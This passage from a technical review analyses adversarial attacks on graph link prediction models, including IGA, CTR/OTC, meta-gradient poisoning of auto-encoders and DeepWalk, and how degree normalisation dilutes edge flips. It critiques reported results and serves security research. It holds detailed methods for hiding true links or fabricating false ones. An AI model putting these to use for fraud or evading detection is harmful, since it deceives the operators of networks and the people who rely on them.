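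The budget makes success against these methods easier still. Suppose the two ends of the target share $c$ neighbours. Each end then has at least $c$ edges, so

$$d_u+d_v\ge 2c$$

and deleting one edge for each shared neighbour takes at most half the budget. The count is then zero, which is below any threshold for predicting a link. Random walks are just as vulnerable. The attacker can delete every edge at whichever end has fewer, again for at most half the budget, and no walk will reach it. An attacker with a budget equal to the link degree could thus guarantee success against either method with a pencil and a list of friends. The near-perfect rates show that the GAE's gradient finds the right edges, but they don't show that a gradient was necessary.

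Waniek and colleagues had a method that needs no gradient a month before the IGA paper appeared. To hide a tie between $x$ and $w$, their CTR ("closed triad removal") heuristic has $w$ unfriend people who are friends with $x$. If $w$ wants to hide several ties, CTR picks the person whose removal affects the most of them. A second heuristic, OTC ("open triad creation"), instead adds friends who lower the hidden pair's score or raise the scores of other unconnected pairs, so that the hidden pair drops down the ranking.

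Waniek and colleagues tested CTR and OTC on a telephone network with 248,763 users and 829,725 edges, where the attacker could make ten changes to hide one of the 1,000 highest-ranked ties. CTR worked better, lowering both AUC and average precision. OTC had less effect on average precision and none on AUC, and alternating between the two brought no extra benefit. Waniek and colleagues also proved that finding the best possible set of changes is NP-complete for all nine formulas, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

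*Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2018), from the same month, also studies deleting edges to shared neighbours and reaches a similar result about how difficult this is. Chen and colleagues were therefore wrong to believe that theirs was the first attack on link prediction, although both earlier papers attack formulas for the similarity of two nodes, while IGA attacks a trained neural network.

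In the 2018 tests, the GAE was the hardest predictor to attack, a finding Li and colleagues later repeated when they explained why its variational version deserved a separate attack. The predictors were tested on different target sets, which weakens the comparison but probably does not overturn it. On the yeast network, the average budget against the GAE lay between those for common neighbours and LRW3, yet IGA did much worse against the GAE than against either. IGA also used the GAE's own gradients, which should have made the GAE the easiest to attack.

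A more serious problem is that the GAE probably kept the weights it learned from the original network, which included the edges the attacker later deleted. Common neighbours and random walks retain nothing from the original network. Some of the GAE's apparent robustness may come from these old weights, and an owner who retrained the model on the altered network would lose that part.

### IGA-LWP: attacking the weight of a link

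Pu and colleagues tested IGA-LWP, which slightly changes the weights of existing edges, on a graph auto-encoder called SEA. SEA estimates link weights and uses attention to learn how much each neighbour should count. Each node starts with a list of its edge weights and a second list of how many neighbours it shares with every other node.

The attacker's loss is the squared error on the target, $(w_{uv}-w'_{uv})^2$, where $w_{uv}$ is the true weight and $w'_{uv}$ is the prediction. IGA-LWP increases the prediction's existing error in the same direction, so an underestimate becomes a larger underestimate, whereas IGA has to push a score across a threshold in a known direction.

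The four networks are small. The largest connects 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine, through 13,828 edges weighted by the number of messages they exchanged. The others map the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* (296 nodes), its metabolism (453) and co-authorship among network scientists (575). Pu and colleagues hid 10% of the edges, trained SEA on the rest and chose their targets from the hidden ones. The table gives the root mean squared error on the targets with an attack budget of half the link degree. In the local attacks, the attacker could change only edges at one end of the target.

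| Network | No attack | Random, local | IGA-LWP, local | IGA-LWP, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.301 | 0.321 |
| Metabolism | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.184 | 0.210 |
| Co-authorship | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Student messages | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.309 | 0.313 |

These errors are on a compressed scale because Pu and colleagues first replace every weight $w$ with $e^{-1/w}$. In the neuron network, this turns the original weights of 1 to 72 into values from 0.37 to 0.99. The error of 0.321 after the global attack is about half of that range, so the predictions there were practically useless.

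The correlation between predicted and true weights also fell under the global attack, from 0.42 to −0.12 for the neurons, from 0.66 to −0.14 for the metabolic network and from 0.52 to −0.22 for the student messages. A model that avoids extreme predictions tends to underestimate strong links and overestimate weak ones. An attack that enlarges these errors will lower the predictions for strong links and raise those for weak ones until their order reverses, which makes the correlation negative.

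The attack did the least damage on the co-authorship network, where the correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.61. The average node there has fewer than four edges, compared with nine to fifteen in the other three networks, so a budget of half the link degree allows very few changes. When Pu and colleagues varied the budget of the local attack, the error kept growing as the attacker changed more weights, while random changes added little or nothing. A third method, which changes the weights of edges whose ends share many neighbours, did hardly better than random.

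Location accounts for part of the damage. Random changes at one end of the target caused 5% to 27% of the increase in error that IGA-LWP caused under the same restriction, and random changes across the whole network caused almost none. The 27% figure comes from the co-authorship network. Where a node has only a few edges, a random choice among them will often hit one that matters to the prediction.

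The size of the changes is unclear, because Pu and colleagues say that all the attacks used the same magnitude but do not report it. One of their formulas makes each step proportional to the gradient, their pseudocode uses a fixed step, and the competing attacks change each weight by a fixed proportion of its value. The pseudocode also allows IGA-LWP to choose the same edge in several rounds, so it may have made a few large changes where the random attack made many small ones. Some of its advantage could come from that difference.

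The altered networks also misled other models. Pu and colleagues used DeepWalk, node2vec and a graph convolutional network to predict link weights in the networks that the local attack had produced. In every combination of model and network, IGA-LWP caused a larger average error than either competing attack. Unlike a success rate, an average error doesn't show how many targets the attack failed on, because a few badly wrong predictions can produce the same average as a moderate shift in all of them.

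Pu and colleagues call the robustness of link weight prediction "largely unexplored", but there was some earlier work. Lizurej, Michalak and Dziembowski (2023), in *On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks*, studied a method for predicting ratings, such as how much one user of a trading site trusts another, in networks where the weights can be negative. The best manipulation is hard to compute for both this method and the similarity formulas. A simple rule of thumb does nearly as much harm to the similarity formulas as an attacker could want, but Lizurej and colleagues found that the rating method can also be difficult to manipulate in practice.

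## Attacks on models that are trained on the altered graph

An attacker who poisons a graph has to choose his flips before he knows what weights they will lead to. The victim trains on the altered graph $A'$, and the attack works only if the predictions are still wrong after that training. Researchers write this as a two-level problem:

$$\max_{A'}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(A';\theta(A')\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(A')=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{\text{train}}(A';\theta)$$

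The graph $A'$ can differ from $A$ in only as many node pairs as the budget allows. The formula on the right describes the victim's ordinary training, and the one on the left describes the attacker's search for the graph that gives the victim the worst outcome.

Testing every possible flip is impractical, even if the attacker makes only one. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of papers, and the attacker would have to train a new model for each. If one training run took ten seconds, the search would take 424 days. Two flips would give almost seven trillion combinations. The attacker therefore needs to estimate the result of training on an altered graph without doing the training.

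### Differentiating through the training steps

IGA avoids the problem by pretending that the weights won't change. A meta-gradient keeps them in the calculation. Training is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, all of which use the adjacency matrix, so it is possible to differentiate the final weights by an entry of that matrix. In gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta_k}$$

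and differentiating both sides by $A_{ij}$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dA_{ij}}=\Big(I-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta_k^2}\Big)\frac{d\theta_k}{dA_{ij}}-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta_k\,\partial A_{ij}}$$

The starting weights are random and don't depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/dA_{ij}=0$. Each training step then adds a new effect of the edge (the last term) and carries over the effects of earlier steps, usually somewhat reduced. The attacker can compute the derivatives for all entries in one pass with standard software, which records the training steps and works backwards through them.

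A model with a single weight is enough to try this out. Suppose it predicts $a\theta$ for some link, where $a$ is the strength of one edge and is currently 1. The correct answer is 1, training minimises half the squared error, $\theta$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-a^2/2$, so after $k$ steps the prediction is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)^k$$

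The table gives the derivative of this prediction by $a$, first as IGA would compute it and then as a meta-gradient.

| Training steps | Derivative with the weight held fixed | Derivative through training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

After one training step, the edge matters twice as much as the fixed-weight derivative implies, because a stronger edge also speeds up learning. After ten steps it hardly matters, because the weight adjusts to compensate. A real graph auto-encoder (GAE) has millions of pairs to fit and can't compensate as fully, but the example gives some idea of how much the edge's computed effect can depend on the number of training steps the attacker differentiates through.

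Attacking a model trained for more steps also takes more memory, because working backwards requires the intermediate results of every step. For a GAE, these include a table of scores for all pairs of nodes. Over 200 training steps, these tables take up about 6 gigabytes for Cora and more than 300 for PubMed. An attacker can save memory by recomputing some results when needed, which takes longer, or by differentiating through only part of the training.

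*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) used meta-gradients to solve the two-level problem for GNNs that classify nodes. The term "meta-gradient" comes from meta-learning, in which researchers differentiate through training to find, for example, starting weights that help a model learn new tasks quickly.

A meta-gradient depends on which data the model trains on, which can distort the attacker's choices. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues) describes a bias of this kind in node classification, where the meta-gradient favours flips at the nodes whose labels are used in training. Link prediction has no obvious equivalent, because the usual GAE loss covers every pair of nodes.

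### Poisoning node embeddings without simulating the training

For some models, there is a formula for what training will achieve, and an attacker can use it instead of training the model. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, used such a formula to attack DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks. A meta-gradient would not work directly on DeepWalk because sampling a random walk is not differentiable.

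Earlier researchers had shown that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk approximately factorises a matrix that depends only on the graph:

$$\hat M=\ln\max(M,1),\qquad M=c\,\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\Big)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A$$

$D$ has the plain degrees $d_i$ on its diagonal. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk at node $i$ steps to node $j$. The sum covers walks of up to $T$ steps, with $T=5$ in the tests. Dividing by the degree of $j$ corrects for the tendency of walks to arrive at well-connected nodes. The constant $c$ depends on the number of edges and the training settings. The logarithm and the maximum apply to each entry separately.

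If each node gets a vector of $K$ numbers, the best possible factorisation keeps the $K$ largest singular values of $\hat M$ and loses the rest. The remaining error is

$$L=\sqrt{\sigma_{K+1}^2+\sigma_{K+2}^2+\dots+\sigma_N^2}$$

This is the loss after perfect training. It contains no weights, so the two-level problem becomes a single-level problem. The attacker wants a graph that is hard to compress into $K$ numbers per node.

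He would still have to compute the singular values anew for every flip he considers. To avoid this, Bojchevski and Günnemann start from the eigenvectors that satisfy $Au=\lambda Du$. They show that flipping the pair $ij$ changes an eigenvalue by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda\approx\pm\Big(2u_iu_j-\lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2)\Big)$$

with a plus for adding the edge and a minus for deleting it. Once the attacker has the eigenvectors, he needs only the two entries $u_i$ and $u_j$ to evaluate a flip.

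An eigenvector with $\lambda$ close to 1 often separates two loosely connected communities, with positive entries in one and negative entries in the other. Take $\lambda=0.9$ and entries of size 0.05. Adding an edge within a community changes the eigenvalue by 0.0005, while adding one between the communities changes it by −0.0095. The edge between communities therefore disturbs this part of the structure 19 times as much. (The loss above depends on the singular values that the vectors leave out, so this doesn't mean that the attack always prefers such edges.)

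Bojchevski and Günnemann use the new eigenvalues to compute upper bounds on the singular values, then use those bounds to estimate the loss. The estimate leaves out the logarithm because they had no way to work out how it changes the singular values. To find out how much this matters, they compared the estimated loss with the actual loss for 20,000 randomly chosen possible flips on Cora. The correlation was 0.90 for vectors of 32 numbers.

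They also tried an approximation that they could differentiate with respect to the entries of $A$, which is closer to what IGA does. Its correlation with the actual loss was only 0.11. Such a weak correlation is a concern for any attack that ranks edges by gradient, although they tested a different model and most of the randomly drawn flips would not be near the top of an attacker's list.

The attack can delete any existing edge except one per node, which it keeps so that no node becomes isolated. For additions, it chooses from 20,000 randomly drawn unconnected pairs. It evaluates each flip once and makes those with the highest estimated loss. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues between flips did not help, whereas recomputing the gradient helped IGA considerably. This is probably because Bojchevski and Günnemann aimed to damage the whole embedding, so their flips can be far apart and hardly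 affect one another, while IGA concentrates its flips around a single pair.

#### The version for link prediction

Because a general increase in the loss is not the best goal for link prediction, Bojchevski and Günnemann made a second version that attacks a chosen set of node pairs. It estimates how a flip would change the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, which gives approximate new vectors for all nodes. This takes minutes rather than seconds, mostly because of a calculation that the attacker does once and reuses for every flip. The attacker then scores the target pairs by the dot products of their new vectors, computes the average precision (AP), and picks the flips that lower it most. The attacker is not allowed to flip the target pairs themselves.

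Bojchevski and Günnemann targeted 10% of the edges in Cora, which were withheld from the victim model, and three times as many unconnected pairs. After retraining DeepWalk on the poisoned graph, they measured a fall in AP of almost 10% for flips amounting to about 12.5% of the edges. Their version of Cora has just under 8,000 edges, so this was about 1,000 flips for some 3,200 target pairs, or about one flip for every three targets. The attack beat all the simple baselines, but it needed many flips to cause moderate damage.

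#### Do the flips work on other models?

A poisoning attacker often doesn't know which model the owner will train. Bojchevski and Günnemann used their general attack to delete edges from Cora and Citeseer, then trained six different models on the altered graphs. These tests measured how well the models classified nodes, so they are only indirect evidence about link prediction.

The damage carried over to other models. Deleting 250 edges from Cora, about 3% of the total, lowered DeepWalk's score by 3.6 points, node2vec's by 2.0 and a graph convolutional network's by 3.3. A baseline that deletes the most central edges lowered DeepWalk's and node2vec's scores by only 0.6 points each.

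The graph convolutional network is the most interesting of these victims here because the GAE is built from it, but its results are erratic. The central-edge baseline lowered its score by 6.3 points, almost twice as much as the attack did. When the number of deletions was doubled to 500, the attack lowered the score by only 2.3 points and the baseline by 0.6. More deletions should not do less harm, so the score presumably varies by a few points from one training run to the next, and differences of this size mean little.

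### One gradient for a whole training run

Li and colleagues used a meta-gradient to attack the variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE). The attacker trains his own VGAE on the original graph. After every epoch, which is one pass through the training data, he computes the attack loss on the target link and adds it to a running total. This is the same loss $L_t$ that IGA uses. When training is over, he differentiates the total by every entry of the adjacency matrix:

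$$\tilde g_{ij}=\frac{d}{dA_{ij}}\sum_{k} L_t(A;\theta_k)$$

He then turns this gradient into flips by the same rule as in IGA, and the victim trains on the result.

The victim makes its predictions with the weights it has at the end of training, whereas the sum is meant to reflect all of training. In the one-weight example above, the derivatives over ten steps add up to 3.98, with 90% of that from the first five steps, while the derivative at the tenth step is 0.02. An attacker who relied on the sum would rate the edge as important, although it has almost no effect by the end of training.

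The sum may still have an advantage. The victim starts from different random weights than the surrogate and will end up with different final weights, so an edge that matters throughout the surrogate's training may be a safer choice than one that matters only for its final weights. Li and colleagues do not compare the sum with the last epoch alone, so it is unclear which consideration matters more.

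Their pseudocode also doesn't show whether the derivative passes through the weight updates. If it does not, the result is the sum of the gradients that IGA would have computed after each epoch, which leaves out the effect of the flips on training. They describe "unrolling the training process", which suggests that they use the full derivative. But computing it in the straightforward way on PubMed would run into the memory problem described earlier.

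All the flips come from one gradient, computed on the unaltered graph. In the seven-node example, two flips were enough to make a single ranking wrong.

### Success rates from 20 attempts

Li and colleagues tested the attack on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with budgets of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of all links. They compared it with IGA and several other methods, retraining the victim on the poisoned graph each time. Of these other methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the flips as fractions, adjusts them all together and then turns them into actual flips. DICE uses no gradient. MetaBase is Li and colleagues' name for Zügner and Günnemann's attack. Random rewiring removes random links and reconnects them elsewhere.

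The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR) over the nine combinations of network and budget in the first version of the paper.

| Attack | Dissolution | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| IGA | 25–35% | 45–60% |
| DICE | 30–40% | 50–65% |
| PGD | 35–40% | 55–65% |
| MetaBase | 35–45% | 60–70% |
| Li and colleagues | 40–50% | 90–100% |

Each of the underlying rates rests on only 20 attempts, so a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. With a budget of 1% on Cora, the new attack hid nine links and IGA hid five. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in three.

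The ordering is more consistent than this suggests, since the new attack did better than IGA in all nine dissolution tests. But the tests are not independent if the same 20 links were used for all three budgets, which may well be the case. If each network is counted once, at the 5% budget, the new attack hid 30 of 60 links and IGA hid 19. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the new attack is probably better than IGA at hiding links, but this is not certain. The evidence that it hides links better than MetaBase is weak, and the two are tied at 40% on PubMed with the smallest budget.

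The evidence for activation is much stronger. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack created the false link in all 20 attempts at every budget, although with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for each success rate still runs from 83% to 100%. MetaBase succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on Cora with the smallest budget. If the two attacks were equally effective, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

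#### Why activation is easier

For every method in the table, creating a false prediction was easier than suppressing a true one. (One sentence in the discussion by Li and colleagues states the reverse, but their tables, their next sentence and their conclusion all support this result.) Li and colleagues compare it to social life, where making a new connection is generally simpler than breaking an old one. The VGAE's training loss offers a more concrete reason.

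On Cora, the training loss gives each link about 670 times the weight of a non-link. An attacker who adds an edge therefore also adds a heavily weighted training example in favour of that edge. Deleting an edge leaves one non-link with hardly any weight among more than seven million entries.

This matters most if the attacker may flip the target pair itself, as the pseudocode allows. For activation, the attacker could add the false link to the training graph. The victim model would then learn that the link is correct, so a success rate of 100% would not be very surprising. Li and colleagues may have excluded the target pair in their program. Flipping it also doesn't guarantee success, because the pseudocode for IGA allows it too, and IGA succeeded in at most 60% of attempts. But if they excluded the target pair from their version of IGA and not from their own attack, the comparison was unfair.

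Without the trick, an attacker could still use 54 edge flips, the smallest budget on Cora, to connect two unrelated papers to the same 27 neighbours. The new edges would overwhelm whatever structure the two papers had before.

The same budget is more than enough to delete every edge at both ends of most targets, which makes the failures in dissolution more striking. On PubMed, the budget was at least 443 flips for each target, and the attack still failed on at least half of the targets.

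A plausible explanation is the word features, which give even a paper without citations a vector based on its own words. If the victim model learns from the rest of the network that papers with similar words tend to cite each other, it can still predict the link between two isolated papers. Li and colleagues did not run a test without features, which would show how much of the resistance comes from them.

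#### What a larger budget adds

Raising the budget from 1% to 5% made little difference to the targeted attack. On Cora, dissolution succeeded ten times instead of nine. Li and colleagues suggest that attacking a single link takes few modifications. If so, all their budgets were larger than necessary, and the tests don't show how well the attack would work with three or ten flips, which is closer to what a fraudster could manage.

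They also attacked whole sets of links, such as the test set, by including every link in the attack loss. The budget mattered more here, as expected when many targets share the same flips. The area under the curve (AUC) and AP fell considerably as the budget grew, and the new attack did slightly better than the others. However, an attacker who targets the test set has to know which links are in it, and outside an experiment he usually would not.

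### When gradients don't beat a simple rule

DICE did at least as well as IGA in all 18 comparisons, nine for dissolution and nine for activation. This is surprising because IGA did far better than DICE in the tests by Chen and colleagues. With 20 attempts per rate, DICE's small lead is not meaningful in itself, but the results show no sign that the gradient of a fixed model helps to choose edges once the victim retrains.

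Several differences between the two sets of tests could be responsible. Li and colleagues retrained the victim, which Chen and colleagues probably didn't do. Li and colleagues also gave the victim word features and allowed far more flips on an average target. When an attacker can delete every edge around the target, the order of deletion doesn't matter much, so a careful ranking loses its advantage. The two teams may also have adapted DICE to a single link in different ways.

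Randomly rewiring 1% of Cora's links would add or remove an edge at the ends of only about one target in seven, if those ends have four links each. Still, two of the 20 real links disappeared from the predictions, and three of the 20 false ones appeared. The rewiring probably did not cause most of these changes. A VGAE starts from random weights and draws random numbers during training, so two runs on the same graph can disagree about pairs whose scores are close to 0.5.

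One could measure this by retraining the victim on the unaltered graph and counting how many predictions change. Li and colleagues don't report such a count. If about 10% change, then perhaps two in five of the successes in IGA's 25% success rate for dissolution on Cora would have happened without the attack.

### Which edges the attacks choose

The attack by Li and colleagues mostly adds edges. They compare a Cora graph before and after the attack, using larger budgets than in the main tests.

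| | Original | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 4,488 | 4,656 | 4,986 | 5,358 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average path length | 6.79 | 6.42 | 5.80 | 5.00 |
| Longest shortest path | 21 | 21 | 18 | 14 |

The original count is lower than Cora's 5,429 links, presumably because the test links had already gone. A net gain of 168 edges at the 5% budget corresponds to roughly 220 additions and 50 deletions, if the percentage refers to all 5,429 links. At 10% it would be about 520 additions and only 20 deletions. (The percentage can't refer to the 4,488 edges throughout, because the gain of 498 at the 10% budget is more than 10% of that.)

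The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other. In a sparse network, adding edges between randomly chosen papers would shorten the paths but tend to lower this coefficient. Here it rises, so many of the new edges must complete triangles. This is consistent with an attack that creates shared neighbours to raise a pair's score, but Li and colleagues don't say which links this attack targeted, so it is hard to interpret the result further.

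They describe the changes at 5% as unnoticeable, and the network as a whole does look much the same. But the neighbourhood of a single target can change a lot. If even half of 54 flips add edges to one paper, it goes from about four links to about thirty, and anyone who looked at that paper would notice.

When Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked individual nodes to make a classifier misclassify them, they kept the number of flips closer to the target's original degree, allowing three more flips than the node had edges. They succeeded for 78% of the nodes in Cora, compared with 34% for random flips, and every baseline failed completely on nodes of high degree. They considered only flips at the target node because flips elsewhere had done much less damage in early trials.

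They also looked for a simple description of the edges their general attack picks. The 1,000 highest-ranked edges in Cora connect nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality, a measure of how important an edge is in the network, is spread much like that of the other edges. So looking for hubs or bridges would not help an attacker find these edges or a defender filter them out.

Among the simple baseline rules, deleting edges between high-degree nodes raised DeepWalk's loss the most, but another rule did more damage to the classifier that used the vectors. A network can become harder to compress in ways that don't affect a particular task. For an attacker targeting one link, choosing the right quantity to maximise may therefore matter as much as maximising it well.

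Whether additions or deletions do more harm seems to depend on the network and the task. On a network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered the classifier's performance by more than 23%, while deletions lowered it less. In the link prediction test on Cora, deletions had the stronger effect. Bojchevski and Günnemann also found a method of adding edges that worked better than choosing them directly. The program first adds several times as many random edges as the budget allows, then uses its estimate to decide which of them to remove.

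A more realistic version of the attack protects some nodes and discards every flip that involves them. The damage shrank as the share of protected nodes rose from 10% to 50%. Protecting half the nodes at random leaves only about a quarter of all node pairs open to attack, but the attack still damaged the vectors more than the baselines did.

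## Edges that barely move a link's score

Many of the edge flips available to an attacker would do little harm. A graph autoencoder (GAE) collects information from a small part of the graph around each node, averages it to build the node's vector, and predicts a link between two nodes when the dot product of their vectors is positive. Any of these steps can remove most or all of a flip's effect. This is easiest to see when the trained weights are held fixed, as in an evasion attack, because retraining can spread the effect of a single edge across the whole graph.

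### How far an edge change reaches

In the two-round GAE, the vector of node $u$ is

$$z_u=\sum_k S_{uk}\,h_kW_1,\qquad h_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l S_{kl}\,w_l\Big)$$

Here $w_l$ is the trained starting vector of node $l$, and $h_k$ is the vector of node $k$ after the first round. $S_{ij}$ is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same node, so the sum only includes nodes within two hops of $u$. The nonzero entries of $S$ also depend on the degrees of the nodes they join, so the formula uses the degrees of nodes up to two hops away, but nothing else from the graph.

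| Distance from $u$ to the nearer end of the flipped edge | What changes in $u$'s vector |
|---|---|
| 0 (the edge touches $u$) | which neighbours $u$ collects from, and the weight of each |
| 1 | what that neighbour collected in the first round, and its weight |
| 2 | only the weight of that node's starting vector |
| 3 or more | nothing |

Flipping an edge has exactly zero effect on the score of a target link $uv$ when both ends of the edge are more than two hops from $u$ and from $v$. Adding such an edge can't bring distant nodes into range, because any path from $u$ or $v$ across it has at least four steps.

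*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two routes for a GNN without ReLU that classifies nodes. Removing an edge stops vectors from passing along it and lowers the degrees of both ends, which gives their remaining edges more weight.

At a distance of two hops, only the degree matters, and the effect is small. Suppose that everyone in a network has three friends, and ignore ReLU. The weights that $u$ gives to the starting vectors then add up to 1, and a node two hops away, reached by a single path, has a weight of 0.0625. If that node makes a new friend further out, its weight falls to

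$$\frac14\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot5}}\approx0.0559$$

Less than 1% of the total weight has changed, and the new friend's own vector never reaches $u$.

The score may stay the same even when $u$'s or $v$'s vector changes. In the seven-node example, $e$ is two hops from $v$ and four from $u$. If $e$ befriends an eighth person, $e$ contributes slightly less to $v$'s vector. In the stripped-down model with one-hot vectors, $e$ contributes nothing to $u$'s vector, so the dot product stays exactly the same. In a trained GAE, the starting vectors overlap, so the score would probably change a little.

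In a sparse network, most node pairs are too far from a target link to affect its score. If every paper in Cora had four neighbours and no neighbourhoods overlapped, 17 papers would lie within two hops of each end of the link, counting the end itself, for a total of 34. Of Cora's 3.7 million pairs, 97.5% would include none of these papers and so have no effect. Some papers have many more links, but even with 100 papers within two hops of each end, the share would be 86%.

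In the Facebook network, by contrast, a user has 44 friends on average, and as many as 1,900 of the 4,039 users could be within two hops. Most pairs of users may therefore be within range of a given target, so being out of range does not explain why random flips failed there.

### Division by degree

An edge within range can still have little effect, because the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_k+1)}$ shrinks as either end gains neighbors. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) uses this to bound how much a change in the edges can alter a GNN's output.

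They consider an operation that leaves all degrees unchanged. It takes two edges, $uv$ and $u'v'$, deletes both, and adds $uu'$ and $vv'$ instead. Because the degrees stay the same, only the entries of $S$ for these four pairs change. The bound is

$$\|S'-S\|\;\le\;\max_u\frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}}$$

The left side is the largest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch a vector; for $S$ itself, this factor is 1. $R_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among the nodes that $u$ gains or loses as neighbours. One rewiring among four people gives a bound of 0.5 if each has 3 friends and 0.02 if each has 99. Spreading several rewirings over the network keeps $R_u$, and therefore the bound, low.

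Kenlay and colleagues turn the bound on $S$ into a bound on the vectors by multiplying it by the number of rounds, the norms of the weight matrices and the square root of the number of input features. They suspect the result is loose in practice, and they report no experiments. In the example above, the looseness comes from multiplying worst cases together, not from the bound on $S$, which one rewiring among nodes of equal degree reaches exactly. With one-hot input on Facebook, the square root of the number of features is about 64, so even the rewiring among people with 99 friends gives a bound of 2.5 times the norms of the weight matrices for all the vectors taken together. That is far too large to guarantee that any particular score will stay about the same.

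The bound also assumes fixed weights and unchanged degrees, but IGA's edge flips change them. It can suggest which factors affect a link's score, but it doesn't guarantee that a given link is safe from attack.

In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) use random walks to derive a similar dependence on degree. They show that the expected derivative of node $j$'s output with respect to node $i$'s input is proportional to the probability that a walk from $j$ ends at $i$. The walk takes one step per GNN round, and each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours.

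Suppose that $u$ has 3 friends and one of them, $k$, has 99. A two-step walk from $u$ goes through $k$ to a particular friend $l$ of $k$ with probability

$$\frac14\cdot\frac1{100}=\frac1{400}$$

If $k$ had only 3 friends, the probability would be 1/16. Deleting the edge between $k$ and $l$ removes a share of the information reaching $u$ equal to this probability, so edges around a popular friend have very little effect on $u$.

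That last step from features to edges is an inference, because Ma, Ding and Mei changed nodes' features, not the edges. Their result also needs two assumptions. The first is that the GNN takes plain averages, but the GAE divides by the square roots of two nodes' degrees. The second is that each path through the network's calculations passes through ReLU independently and with the same probability, but nothing about training ensures this. In the example, the first assumption doesn't change the result, since the GAE's own formula also gives 1/400 if ReLU is ignored and $l$ has 3 friends.

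Experimental evidence for dilution comes from node classification. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models to classify the papers in Cora, fixed their weights and then changed 1,000 edges. When the pairs of papers are drawn at random, nearly all the changes add edges, and about half of the papers gain at least one false neighbour. With these random changes, the accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN) fell only from 80.1% to 78.3%.

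Zhang and colleagues also chose flips to move the vectors as far as possible. These flips lowered the GCN's accuracy to 77.9%, about the same as random flips did, and moved its vectors only 14% further than random flips. The same method did much more damage to a simplified graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours without dividing by degrees. Random flips lowered the GIN's accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%, and chosen flips lowered it to 56.7%. The chosen flips moved its vectors about 45 times as far as the random ones, although this varied widely between trained copies.

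Dividing by degree seems to limit the effect of even a well-chosen edge flip, but the two models differ in other ways too. The attack targeted all the vectors at once, and an attacker who concentrates on one link can do more damage than these averages suggest.

### Redundant neighbours

A pair with many shared neighbours does not depend much on any one of them. The simple score from the seven-node example makes this easy to calculate. If $u$ and $v$ share $c$ neighbours, and their lists have $m_u$ and $m_v$ members, counting themselves, the score is $c/(m_um_v)$. Deleting the edge from $u$ to a shared neighbour lowers it by the fraction

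$$1-\frac{(c-1)/(m_u-1)}{c/m_u}=\frac{m_u-c}{c\,(m_u-1)}$$

The score falls by 33% with 2 shared neighbours and a list of 4, but by only 2.6% with 20 shared neighbours and a list of 40.

Losing one of 20 shared neighbours would by itself lower the score by 5%. But the deletion also shortens $u$'s list, which gives the other 19 more weight and makes up for about half of the loss. This compensation is largest when nearly every node on $u$'s list is shared. If all 39 of $u$'s neighbours are also neighbours of $v$, deleting one of them from $u$'s list lowers the score by less than 0.1%.

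The attacker has to delete 14 of $u$'s edges to shared neighbours to halve the score in the 20-neighbour case, while two deletions bring the score to zero in the smaller case. This fits the yeast results, in which a fixed budget of three flips worked best on links with low link degrees.

When $u$ loses a neighbour, the weights of the remaining ones rise less in a GAE than in the simple score, because they depend on only the square root of the length of $u$'s list. In a simplified GAE with one round, and with shared neighbours of equal degree, the small neighbourhood loses 42% instead of 33%, which is still far more than the large neighbourhood's loss of 3.8% instead of 2.6%.

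Some shared neighbours can contribute much more to a link's score than others. Suppose that 19 of 20 shared neighbours have 99 edges each and the last has 4. In the stripped-down GAE, the last one counts twenty times as much as each of the others, so deleting $u$'s edge to it cuts the score by 51%. A targeted attack can therefore succeed where random edge flips fail, even around well-connected nodes.

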